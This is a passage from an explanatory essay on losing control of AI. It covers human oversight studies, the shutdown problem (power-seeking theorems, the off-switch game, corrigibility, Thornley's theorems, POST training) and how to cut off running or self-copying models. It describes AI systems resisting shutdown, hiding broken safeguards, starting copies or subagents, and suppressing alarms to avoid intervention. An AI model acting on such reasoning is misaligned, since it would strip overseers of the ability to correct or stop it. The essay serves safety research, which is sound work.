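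This can all happen without a general AI in charge. A logistics program, a trading program and a hiring program could each follow its instructions exactly while people lost their influence over the economy as a whole. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event.

The two accounts differ in how much the AI must be able to do. Narrow software is enough for entanglement, because a country could easily become unable to switch off a payment system that only processes payments. Kulveit's argument about wages and taxes requires AI systems that can together replace most human thinking at work. If those systems always left unfamiliar events and disputes about goals to people, employers and governments would still need those people and would have to offer them something in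 return.

### What it takes to direct a system

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that people's approval of an AI's actions is meaningful only if they have adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse or stop. People who rely on a system have that practical ability only if they have a workable alternative. A hospital board might have the legal right to cancel its scheduling AI, but if it has dismissed the staff who used to make the schedules, it could not use that right without leaving patients without appointments.

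The alternative is probably the easiest of the four to lose by accident, because nobody needs it on a normal day. An organisation that cuts its fallback staff saves money immediately but may take years to notice what it has lost.

Sienicki and Sienicki hold that people can delegate without losing agency, even if they don't supervise every action or understand every component, as long as they can still challenge decisions, replace the system and change its goals. Their definition of permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Their conceptual analysis represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1 but gives no way to measure it, so it is more useful for deciding what to ask about a particular system than for judging how much agency society has already lost.

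### Who still directs the grid

People direct a power grid's fastest automatic controls, such as relays, only through settings they choose in advance. This works for a relay because it does so little that an engineer can foresee what the settings will lead to. An AI that worked out its own responses would be much harder to direct this way. Whittlestone and Clarke doubt that human oversight could work at all for autonomous systems whose decisions are too fast or too hard to understand.

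The operators' work is the part AI is most likely to change. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) described AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy". GridOptions, one of the first such tools in a working control room, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and the operators choose.

For now, operators and regulators both direct the grid. Suppose, though, that a tool like GridOptions became so good that operators accepted its first suggestion 999 times out of 1,000. They would have the same authority as before, but whether they still directed the grid would depend on how they handled the remaining case. They would have a few minutes to see that the plan was bad and find a better one, after months with no reason to practise.

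Regulators have plenty of time to make decisions, but they get their information from the grid companies, which may be getting it from the AI itself. A regulator can order a company to turn off its AI, but obeying could be dangerous if no shift of operators has run the network unaided for ten years. Control at the slow level, by regulators, therefore depends on the skills of operators at the middle level.

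Regular shifts without the tool would preserve those skills but somewhat reduce efficiency. A grid company can probably afford this, since it usually has no competitor in its territory and a regulator can let it pass the cost on to customers. A trading firm that did the same would lose money to its rivals. The pressures that Hendrycks and colleagues describe should therefore be weaker in regulated monopolies than in competitive markets, even though a power outage does more harm.

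### How well people catch mistakes

Experiments give little reason to rely on one person to check a machine's output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast cancer risk. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists thought came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

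| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The wrong suggestions did a great deal of harm, which experience reduced but didn't prevent. However, the researchers had made up the AI and gave it a much higher error rate than a hospital would probably tolerate. Rarer mistakes would do less harm in total, but people might check less carefully for them.

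A simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals found the same pattern. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because the probability could rise that much only if people were nearly always wrong without help. People also deferred more when an answer was harder to check. Explanations from the AI did not reliably help, and sometimes increased trust in wrong answers.

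People can also fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes such omissions from following bad advice. Omissions may matter more in a control room, where operators can't watch every line and rely on software to flag the ones that need attention.

Supervising an AI agent involves more than accepting or rejecting a suggestion. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. Some of the code contained silent defects, which are faults that cause no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied a lot.

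A supervisor's activity and confidence are therefore poor evidence that the supervision works. To test it, an employer would have to plant faults and count how many the supervisor found. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that success depends on the supervisor's ability, how detectable the error is, and how well the available interventions work. Better training won't help much with an error that doesn't show on the screen.

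These experiments are limited evidence about large systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work. A grid control room has several operators, independent alarms and phone contact with neighbouring grids. The experiments provide good evidence against relying on a lone approver, but little evidence about how well a whole organisation would do.

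### Degrees of lost control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* tries to separate small failures of direction from those that should worry governments. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of failure by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop).

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. OpenAI's agent Operator, for example, once bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.
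- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The threshold between the lower two degrees is a loss of about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that sum for inflation. An AI that caused a loss like Knight Capital's $460 million would therefore fall under Deviation, no matter how hard it was to stop.

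Stix and colleagues reached these categories by reviewing 130 works. They found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost. Eight were Bounded and four were Strict. They used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph can't show a disaster that was severe but easy to stop.

Stix and colleagues leave out gradual disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Their method would also have trouble detecting it, because people who lost their influence in a booming economy might suffer no financial loss. They do recognise that losing control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say exactly when control was lost.

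### Limits on what AI may do

Researchers disagree on which AI abilities would make a serious loss of control possible, so Stix and colleagues propose limits that don't depend on the answer. They first consider where an organisation uses an AI and for what purpose. The same model is a minor risk when it transcribes old military documents and a serious one when it selects targets. They count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings, where they want organisations above all to check whether one failure could set off others. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

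They then distinguish affordances, the means an AI has of affecting the world, from permissions, the actions it is authorised to take. An AI may have access to a social media site but permission only to read it. On a power grid, a company could let an AI see the load on each line without connecting it to the switches. If the AI needed that connection, the company could still require an operator to approve each switching action. The general rule is to give an AI only the affordances and permissions its task requires.

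People can apply such limits now with little effort. But the limits make AI less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and military pressure to loosen them as the systems improve. More capable AI might also persuade its users to grant it more access. The limits would help most in organisations that can tolerate being a little slower than their competitors.

### How much people have handed over so far

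AI use is widespread but mostly shallow. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Among US firms of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, August 2026).

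By these figures, most firms are far from dependent on AI. Nearly four in five US firms were not using it, and a company whose profits don't change when it adopts AI could presumably return to its old methods without much trouble. But a national average could hide a few sectors that depend heavily on AI, and surveys of this kind count a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same way as one that lets an agent choose its suppliers.

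Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. It would also help to know how many organisations could operate for a week without their AI.

### Reasons to expect people to stay in charge

People stayed in control through earlier waves of automation. Looms and calculators replaced particular tasks, and workers moved to others that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may also take over the work people would move to. When a calculator does the arithmetic, a person still decides which sums are worth doing, but AI systems increasingly do both. Whether AI breaks the historical pattern depends on how general it becomes, which we can't infer from past automation.

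Competing AI systems might also keep one another in check, as Drexler hopes his services would. A bank's AI can look for errors in a supplier's invoices, and one grid tool can test a rival's plans. Such checks are a good defence against a fault or fraud in one system. They do much less against a change that competitors are all making at the same time, mainly in order to compete.

I think the best reason to doubt that disempowerment would be automatic is that people would still own the AI companies and elect the governments. Labour's share of income could fall to almost nothing while human shareholders collected the profits. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians take great care not to offend them. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. These examples suggest that political rights can outlast the economic need for the people who hold them. Neither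 is a perfect comparison, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and Norway still taxes its citizens. To keep directing the AI systems, owners and voters would also need the same information and alternatives as any other supervisor.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the timetable because gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give schools, courts and parliaments time to adapt. It would not by itself restore skills that people had already lost, so its value would depend on how much they had handed over before it began. Voters who want companies to keep trained staff and working fallbacks have the most leverage while governments still need their labour and taxes.

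## Whether a controlling system would accept being switched off

Even if people keep the skills and the legal right to switch off a controller, the controller might obstruct them. Today's grid software can't do this, because it has no information about its own off switch and no means of blocking it. A more general system could have both. Researchers have studied when such a system would resist being switched off, mostly using simple mathematical models of an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. When they write that an agent "prefers" something, they mean that it reliably chooses it, not that it has feelings.

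### Why almost any goal favours staying on

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because some tendencies, or "drives," will appear in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract them. One of these drives is self-protection.

Even without a survival instinct, an AI could have a reason to avoid being switched off if that would interfere with its goal. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're ...". Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep a power grid at 50 hertz, and it predicts that its replacement would do this slightly worse. A plan that keeps the AI running would then score higher than an otherwise identical plan that lets people replace it, because the grid would spend less time away from 50 hertz.

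The example also shows that the argument fails if the AI predicts that its replacement would do better, because the same goal then favours shutdown. Similarly, an AI whose task ends on Friday has no reason to keep running on Saturday, unless someone might still undo its work.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects more broadly that an AI may have many goals, some of which, such as respecting people's wishes, may favour shutting down on request. Staying on could help with most of its goals and still be the wrong choice overall. Whether the AI resists depends on what its goals are and how much weight each has, which Omohundro's argument leaves open.

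### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this argument mathematically. It uses Markov decision processes, which are models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that tells it what to do in each state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy can beat it. The paper's result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time, so only the rewards in the states where the agent ends up matter.

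Suppose an agent can settle permanently in "off" or in any one of three working states. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy avoids shutdown. If there were a thousand permanent states, each with a different reward, "off" would be best in one out of every thousand assignments.

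The proof works by swapping rewards. If a set of rewards makes "off" the best state, exchanging the reward for "off" with that of a working state produces a set that makes the working state best. Each set of rewards that makes "off" best can therefore be matched with at least one that makes a working state best, and with more if there are more working states. Turner and colleagues proved this for much more complicated environments, including ones where actions have random results.

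They also defined power as how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the "off" state expects 1/2. An agent that can still choose between two permanent states expects 2/3, because it can pick the better one. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of others. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore optimal for most possible rewards, even if those rewards have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

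### From optimal policies to trained models

"Most" in the theorem refers to a count of possible reward functions. It isn't the probability that a real AI will resist shutdown, because engineers don't choose rewards at random. They could give an AI a high reward for switching off when asked. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage power-seeking.

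The theorem also covers only optimal policies, in environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Trained models are rarely optimal at anything complicated, and they usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise, but they didn't prove it. The theorem describes what an optimal agent would tend to do if it could, and doesn't show that the agent would have any means of resisting shutdown.

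Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close part of this gap in 2023 by considering trained agents in new situations. Roughly, they assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. Many of these functions give different rewards in new situations, so the swapping argument applies again, and most of them give more reward for avoiding shutdown if there are enough alternatives to it.

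Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if its training never mentioned one. Similarly, a model that has often complied with shutdown requests would probably comply with a new one. This seems right about current models, which learn general patterns. But training also rewards models for finishing tasks, and they could generalise from this to avoiding interruptions. Which pattern a model follows depends on its particular training, and can't be determined by counting reward functions. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, but researchers dispute what this means.

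### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason for a machine not to disable its off switch. The machine in the paper's model tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can take a possible action at once without asking the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

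Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who always judged correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to that person would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the machine sometimes loses the good action and sometimes carries out the bad one. Deferring is then worth

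$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. The table repeats the calculation for more confident machines.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Machine defers if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10*e* | 0.001 |

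In each row, the limit on *e* equals the machine's estimated chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than that estimate. Judging by the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, few human supervisors would make mistakes rarely enough for a machine that was 95 per cent confident to defer to them.

A machine is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time and the person only 90 per cent, the person gets better results on average when the machine overrides them.

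The danger is that a machine may be 95 per cent confident when it should be 60 per cent confident. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, this machine acts at once, expecting a value of 9, when acting is really worth only 2 and deferring would have been worth 5. Its overconfidence makes it ignore the off switch just when the person most needs it, and from the outside it may look the same as a machine whose confidence is justified.

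A machine is more likely to defer when the possible losses are larger. Suppose it is 95 per cent confident, but the bad outcome is worth −100. Acting at once is worth 4.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 14.5*e*, so the machine defers if *e* is below about 0.34. Even a confident machine could accept shutdown when a disaster is possible, provided it takes into account how bad the disaster would be.

### What the game leaves out

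Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine never has a reason to disable its off switch if the person always judges correctly. If the machine is also unsure whether its planned action is good or bad, it does strictly better by letting the person decide. The machine must treat that decision as evidence about the action, because if it treated a press of the switch as a random event, it would learn nothing by waiting and have no reason to wait.

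Designers can't solve the problem just by making the machine less certain about everything. A machine that is too uncertain can't identify which actions are worth proposing, so it becomes less useful. This loss grows with the number of actions available, and a grid controller has thousands.

Earlier calculations with imperfect people assumed a bell curve for the machine's beliefs and a particular pattern of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error. The machine's choice then depends on only five statistics.

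A machine may also be wrong about the person. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey examined cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider theory behind the off-switch game, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Carey's objection, a machine that starts with wrong assumptions about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent this. It might, for instance, treat every press of the switch as an accident.

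Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another weakness in their own game, which lets a machine learn about the person's wishes only by waiting for a decision. A real machine could read the person's messages or study similar cases. If it expected to learn more that way, it might first disable the switch so that nobody could interrupt it, then investigate and decide. In the 60 per cent example, an investigation that gave the right answer 98 per cent of the time would be worth 5.8, compared with 5 for deferring to a person who errs one time in ten.

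The person and the machine may also see different things. A grid controller might have readings from a substation that the operator can't see, while the operator knows about a repair crew that the controller can't detect. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such cases, where more information can make a machine defer either more or less. Extra information about the substation might show the controller that the operator's concern is unfounded, or that it is justified.

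### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term corrigibility into AI safety in 2015. As Thorstad lists them, their conditions for a corrigible AI are that it

- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

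An AI could allow its operators to press a button and still fail the other conditions. If it noticed that the button's wire had come loose and didn't mention it, the operators would lose control even though the AI hadn't resisted. An AI might also shut down obediently after starting copies of itself elsewhere. *Human Control* (2023) therefore counts a system as shut down only if any subagents it has created are off too.

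One way to make an AI tolerate shutdown is utility indifference, which gives it a compensating reward for switching off. If it expects a reward of 100 for continuing, it also gets 100 for shutting down, so it has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. But it also has no reason to repair the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares and colleagues could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

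The way the compensation is calculated can also cause problems. In one version that Carey examined, the AI receives the reward it would expect once it has reached a state in which people can press the button. Suppose it expects a reward of 60 on a route past the button and 80 on a route that avoids it. Compensation of 60 makes it indifferent to the button once it gets there, but it will choose the route that avoids the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* found that this version could also give an AI a reason to turn itself into an agent with no shutdown button.

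These difficulties come from trying to add acceptance of shutdown to an agent with some other goal. Training could instead reward an AI for deferring and penalise it for avoiding shutdown. *The Veto Variable* describes Christiano's argument that this could plausibly make corrigibility stable, so that a mostly corrigible AI would help its makers keep it corrigible. This hope is reasonable, but the training could also produce a system that defers only when it expects people to notice if it doesn't.

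### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, concentrates on a smaller requirement, that an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He uses three theorems to explain why this is difficult. They cover more kinds of agent than earlier results, which mostly assumed an agent that maximises an expected score.

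In his basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. Its choice changes only the chance of a press. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and these are its three options:

| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 7 |
| Try to prevent the press | 10% | 9.4 |
| Try to cause the press | 90% | 4.6 |

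An agent that values staying on more than shutting down will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. If it instead valued shutting down at 10 and staying on at 4, it would try to get the button pressed. Thornley proves that any agent with a preference either way will act on it, as long as the agent meets six conditions. Most of these conditions, such as thinking at least one step ahead and choosing a better chance of an outcome it prefers, seem hard for a useful agent to do without. The most questionable condition is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

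This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about when it shuts down. Thornley shows that agents that can rank any two outcomes rarely lack such a preference. For example, an agent might run for a short or a long time and discover 0 to 5 facts, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. For a given running time, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. At most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties, so the agent has a preference about when it shuts down in at least 30.

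Thornley's theorem about patience shows that the time and energy needed to interfere with a shutdown button won't reliably deter an agent. Useful agents have to accept some losses now for larger gains later, and an agent that does this will also, in some cases, accept a loss now to influence a later shutdown. If it values only the total number of facts it discovers, it will give up 10 facts today to avoid a shutdown that would lose it 11 tomorrow. The most patient agents will give up the most, and a grid controller that plans repairs months ahead has to be patient.

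Engineers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts they could be confident of success, because "tampering" is a complicated idea and nobody can yet check well enough what an AI has learned. The aversion would have to be strong and general enough to hold in every likely situation.

### Does the agent listen to the request?

Thorstad doesn't dispute Thornley's proofs but thinks they leave out the effect of a person's request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting on the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down when asked. If people urgently demand a shutdown, the agent, like the machine in the off-switch game, should also conclude that continuing may be dangerous.

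Thornley therefore distinguishes ordinary resistance to shutdown from resistance when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. An agent that ignored an emphatic warning about such a catastrophe would have to be badly mistaken about what people want, or care very little about it. He argues that it would be hard to build an AI that always does what people want, but an AI could fall short of that standard without being nearly so indifferent.

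This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorems as a proof that AI will cause extinction. It is less reassuring about a controller that people want to switch off for ordinary reasons. Suppose a government decides to replace a grid AI because it seems to favour some regions over others. The government has no catastrophe to warn the AI about, and the AI may be confident that the government is wrong. If the AI were 95 per cent sure of its plan, and being wrong would do as much harm as being right would do good, it would accept being switched off only if it thought the government made such mistakes less than 5 per cent of the time.

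### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's theorem about the fact-discovering agent assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes. Thornley (2025) drops this assumption in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, where he suggests training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life, from start to shutdown. A POST-agent reliably chooses the better of two one-day lives, but it chooses at random between a one-day life and a ten-day life, however good either one is.

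People have smaller gaps of this kind in their preferences. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. These choices are possible, but no set of numerical scores can represent them, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint.

Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some further conditions will pursue its goals as if it couldn't change its chance of being shut down at any given moment. It would then have no reason to give up anything to prevent a shutdown, even if its goals were bad. For example, an agent that cared only about making paperclips would make as many as it could in the time it had and let people switch it off.

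He thinks POST would be easier to teach than an aversion to resisting shutdown, because it depends much less on what people want. To teach the aversion, engineers would have to convey a great deal about human preferences, such as why an AI that manipulates its users into keeping it is resisting shutdown but one that persuades them by doing good work isn't. To teach POST, they only need to train the agent to choose at random between different lengths. They can lower its reward when it keeps choosing the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices so that it can't alternate.

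Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended this kind of training to larger learning agents and language models. In their simpler tests, an agent collects coins on a small grid and can lengthen the game by moving onto a button. They measure how evenly it chooses between lengths with

$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l)$

where Pr(*l*) is the chance that the game has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. They also measure usefulness, by comparing the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

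Some philosophers argue that gaps in preferences are unstable, because a series of trades could lead an agent to pay for something it could have had for free. An agent that noticed this might fill in the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. Philosophers disagree about whether sticking to the plan is rational, but an engineer only needs an agent that does so.

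Thorstad's main objection is that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 100, while an agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because it compares each game only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

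Part of this loss is unavoidable in Thornley's proposal, since the extra coins come from staying on longer, which he wants the agent not to pursue. The loss could matter for a grid controller. An AI that would give up nothing to prolong its own operation might not arrange repairs to the cooling in its server room if the only benefit was to keep itself running, so people would have to arrange them. That seems a small burden in return for a controller they can switch off, although a company competing with others might not accept it.

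*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines gaps in preferences with uncertainty about what people want. In its model, people send a machine their preferences about its tasks and an instruction about shutdown. The machine can obey the instruction, block it or shut down unprompted. The model requires preferences about the tasks and about shutdown to be independent, so that no task, however valuable, is a reason for staying on.

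### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Other writers argue that control is impossible in principle. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues rely on the theory of what computers can and can't calculate. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They argue that containing it strictly would require simulating what it would do, and that this is impossible in theory as well as in practice.

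The theory goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem. The same limit applies to a program that tries to detect harm:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever harm anyone.
2. Take any harmless program and add an instruction to do something harmful as soon as it stops.
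3. The new program causes harm only if the original one stops.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The checker in this argument has to be right about every program anyone could write, but people who want a safe controller don't need that. They can choose a program whose behaviour they can check, and refuse to run any other. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can still be completely reliable when it returns "safe". It will reject some harmless programs, but engineers only have to write those differently.

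A simple enough program is easy to check. If a controller has one fixed response to each of 64 disturbances, an engineer can test all 64. Larger controllers need mathematical proofs instead, and engineers can make these possible by restricting what the program does, for example by limiting how many times it repeats a step. Rivelli proposes that general AI should design fixed rules for critical systems and leave people to test them, which depends on the rules being simple or restricted enough to check.

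The reply works less well for large neural networks. Engineers train these networks without designing each part, so their structure isn't meant to make checking easy. "Harm" is also much harder to define precisely than "never switch off this line while that one is overloaded". A proof might show that a grid controller obeys such a rule and never writes to the memory that holds its shutdown code, but no comparable proof exists that a leading language model will never manipulate its operators. This is a gap in present knowledge, and the halting problem doesn't show that it will last.

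In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy makes the wider claim that people can't fully control advanced AI, based on results from many fields, including computability theory. People don't fully control a power grid or an army either, since both sometimes do things nobody intended, but they usually regain control quickly enough. Impossibility results rule out guarantees that cover every case, but a society could survive without such guarantees if failures were rare and it could recover from them. Yampolskiy's argument is more worrying if even one failure would be permanent, as it might be with a superintelligence. He is right to expect people who want to build one to explain how they would control it.

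### Controllers that don't represent their own shutdown

Most of these arguments don't apply to many specialised controllers. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board and video games. It has no information about the people who could shut it down and no way to stop them, so its goals don't affect whether it shuts down. The same is true of a protective relay, and of Google's cooling system, which only adjusts pumps and fans. These systems have no representation of shutdown, so they don't accept it the way a corrigible AI would.

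Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can predict the effects of their own shutdown. Thornley's theorems also require that the system can choose to influence the shutdown button, and the off-switch game requires a machine that learns what people want from what they do. A program that calculates the cheapest output for each power station does none of these things. The computability argument still applies, because it covers arbitrary programs, but small, specialised controllers are the programs engineers have the best chance of checking.

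A controller could still learn to avoid shutdown without having any concept of shutdown or of the people who might intervene. The simulated grid controllers in the L2RPN competitions learned to avoid blackouts, as their designers intended, partly because a blackout ended the run. If operators took over whenever a controller raised an alarm, and this also ended the run and its rewards, a controller learning by trial and error might raise fewer alarms, and so keep operators from intervening, because doing so had earned more reward.

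Designers can reduce this risk by choosing carefully what a controller learns from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on learning systems that people sometimes interrupt. As long as there are some limits on how often people interrupt, certain learning methods arrive at the same policy as they would have without interruptions. A grid controller that used such a method would not learn that alarms lower its score just because operators respond to them.

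This gives specialised controllers an advantage, but a large collection of them doesn't necessarily share it. A general AI coordinating a thousand narrow programs could predict what would happen if people switched one off, and might start a replacement elsewhere. If people coordinated the programs instead, the programs wouldn't resist, but the people might, like the agency in Turchin's plan.

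## Cutting off a system that is already running

People may be able to cut off a controller even if shutting it down conflicts with its goals. How hard this is depends largely on where the controller runs.

### One data centre

Suppose the program that coordinates a region's power stations runs on servers in a single building. Its operators can cut the building's electricity, its network connection or the program's access to other systems.

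Cutting the electricity to a data centre stops every calculation, but staff have to shut down the backup power as well as disconnect the building from the grid. Batteries take over as soon as grid power fails, and diesel generators soon follow, often with fuel for a day or more. Cutting all power also stops every other program in the building and erases the servers' working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what went wrong.

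If operators disconnect the network instead, the program keeps running but its instructions no longer reach anything outside. Investigators can study it, and operators can reconnect it if the alarm was false. The power stations receive no instructions in the meantime, so they need local backup controls.

Cancelling access does the least damage. An AI agent usually acts on other systems using passwords and digital keys, which an administrator can cancel within seconds. The agent could then still forecast demand but not change any power station's output. This fails if the agent has obtained other keys that the administrator doesn't know about. When nobody is sure what has gone wrong, disconnecting the network is probably the best first step, because it limits the harm quickly and is easy to undo.

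### One company's model in many places

A leading commercial model runs as many copies in several data centres, some owned by cloud companies. No single switch turns them all off, but the developer has a record of where the copies are because it pays for the machines and sends users' requests to them. Whether it can stop them all quickly depends mostly on how well it has prepared.

The software that manages large groups of servers can obstruct a shutdown because it automatically replaces any copy that fails. If engineers stop the copies without first changing that software's settings, new ones start. The developer also needs an up-to-date list of sites, contacts at each cloud company who will answer at night, and a way to reach them that doesn't depend on the model. Someone must have the authority to order a shutdown before the cause is known. Knight Capital had no such procedure and took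 45 minutes to stop a program that ran on eight servers.

When a model is shut down, its customers can often switch to another company's model. This makes a shutdown less disruptive, and so easier to order, but it can also make the shutdown ineffective. An AI agent typically consists of a model plus instructions, notes and passwords stored in ordinary files. If the model stops responding, a customer can connect the same files to another model and continue the same task. Some businesses have software that does this automatically.

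Switching to a rival model does no harm if the fault was in the stopped model, but the trouble resumes if the fault was in the instructions or if the rival model has the same weakness. A government that wants to end a dangerous activity may therefore have to get several companies to cut off service at once.

### Copies that nobody has listed

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on machines the developer doesn't know about, and a sufficiently capable AI might copy itself. Mowshowitz thinks no one can protect a model's weights from a hostile state if the model runs on all three of the largest American clouds. Once copies have escaped, responders have to find each one.

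A simple calculation shows how fast they would have to work. Suppose that each copy makes *r* new copies a day on average, and that responders then remove a fraction *f* of the total. Each day, the number of copies is multiplied by

$(1+r)(1-f)$

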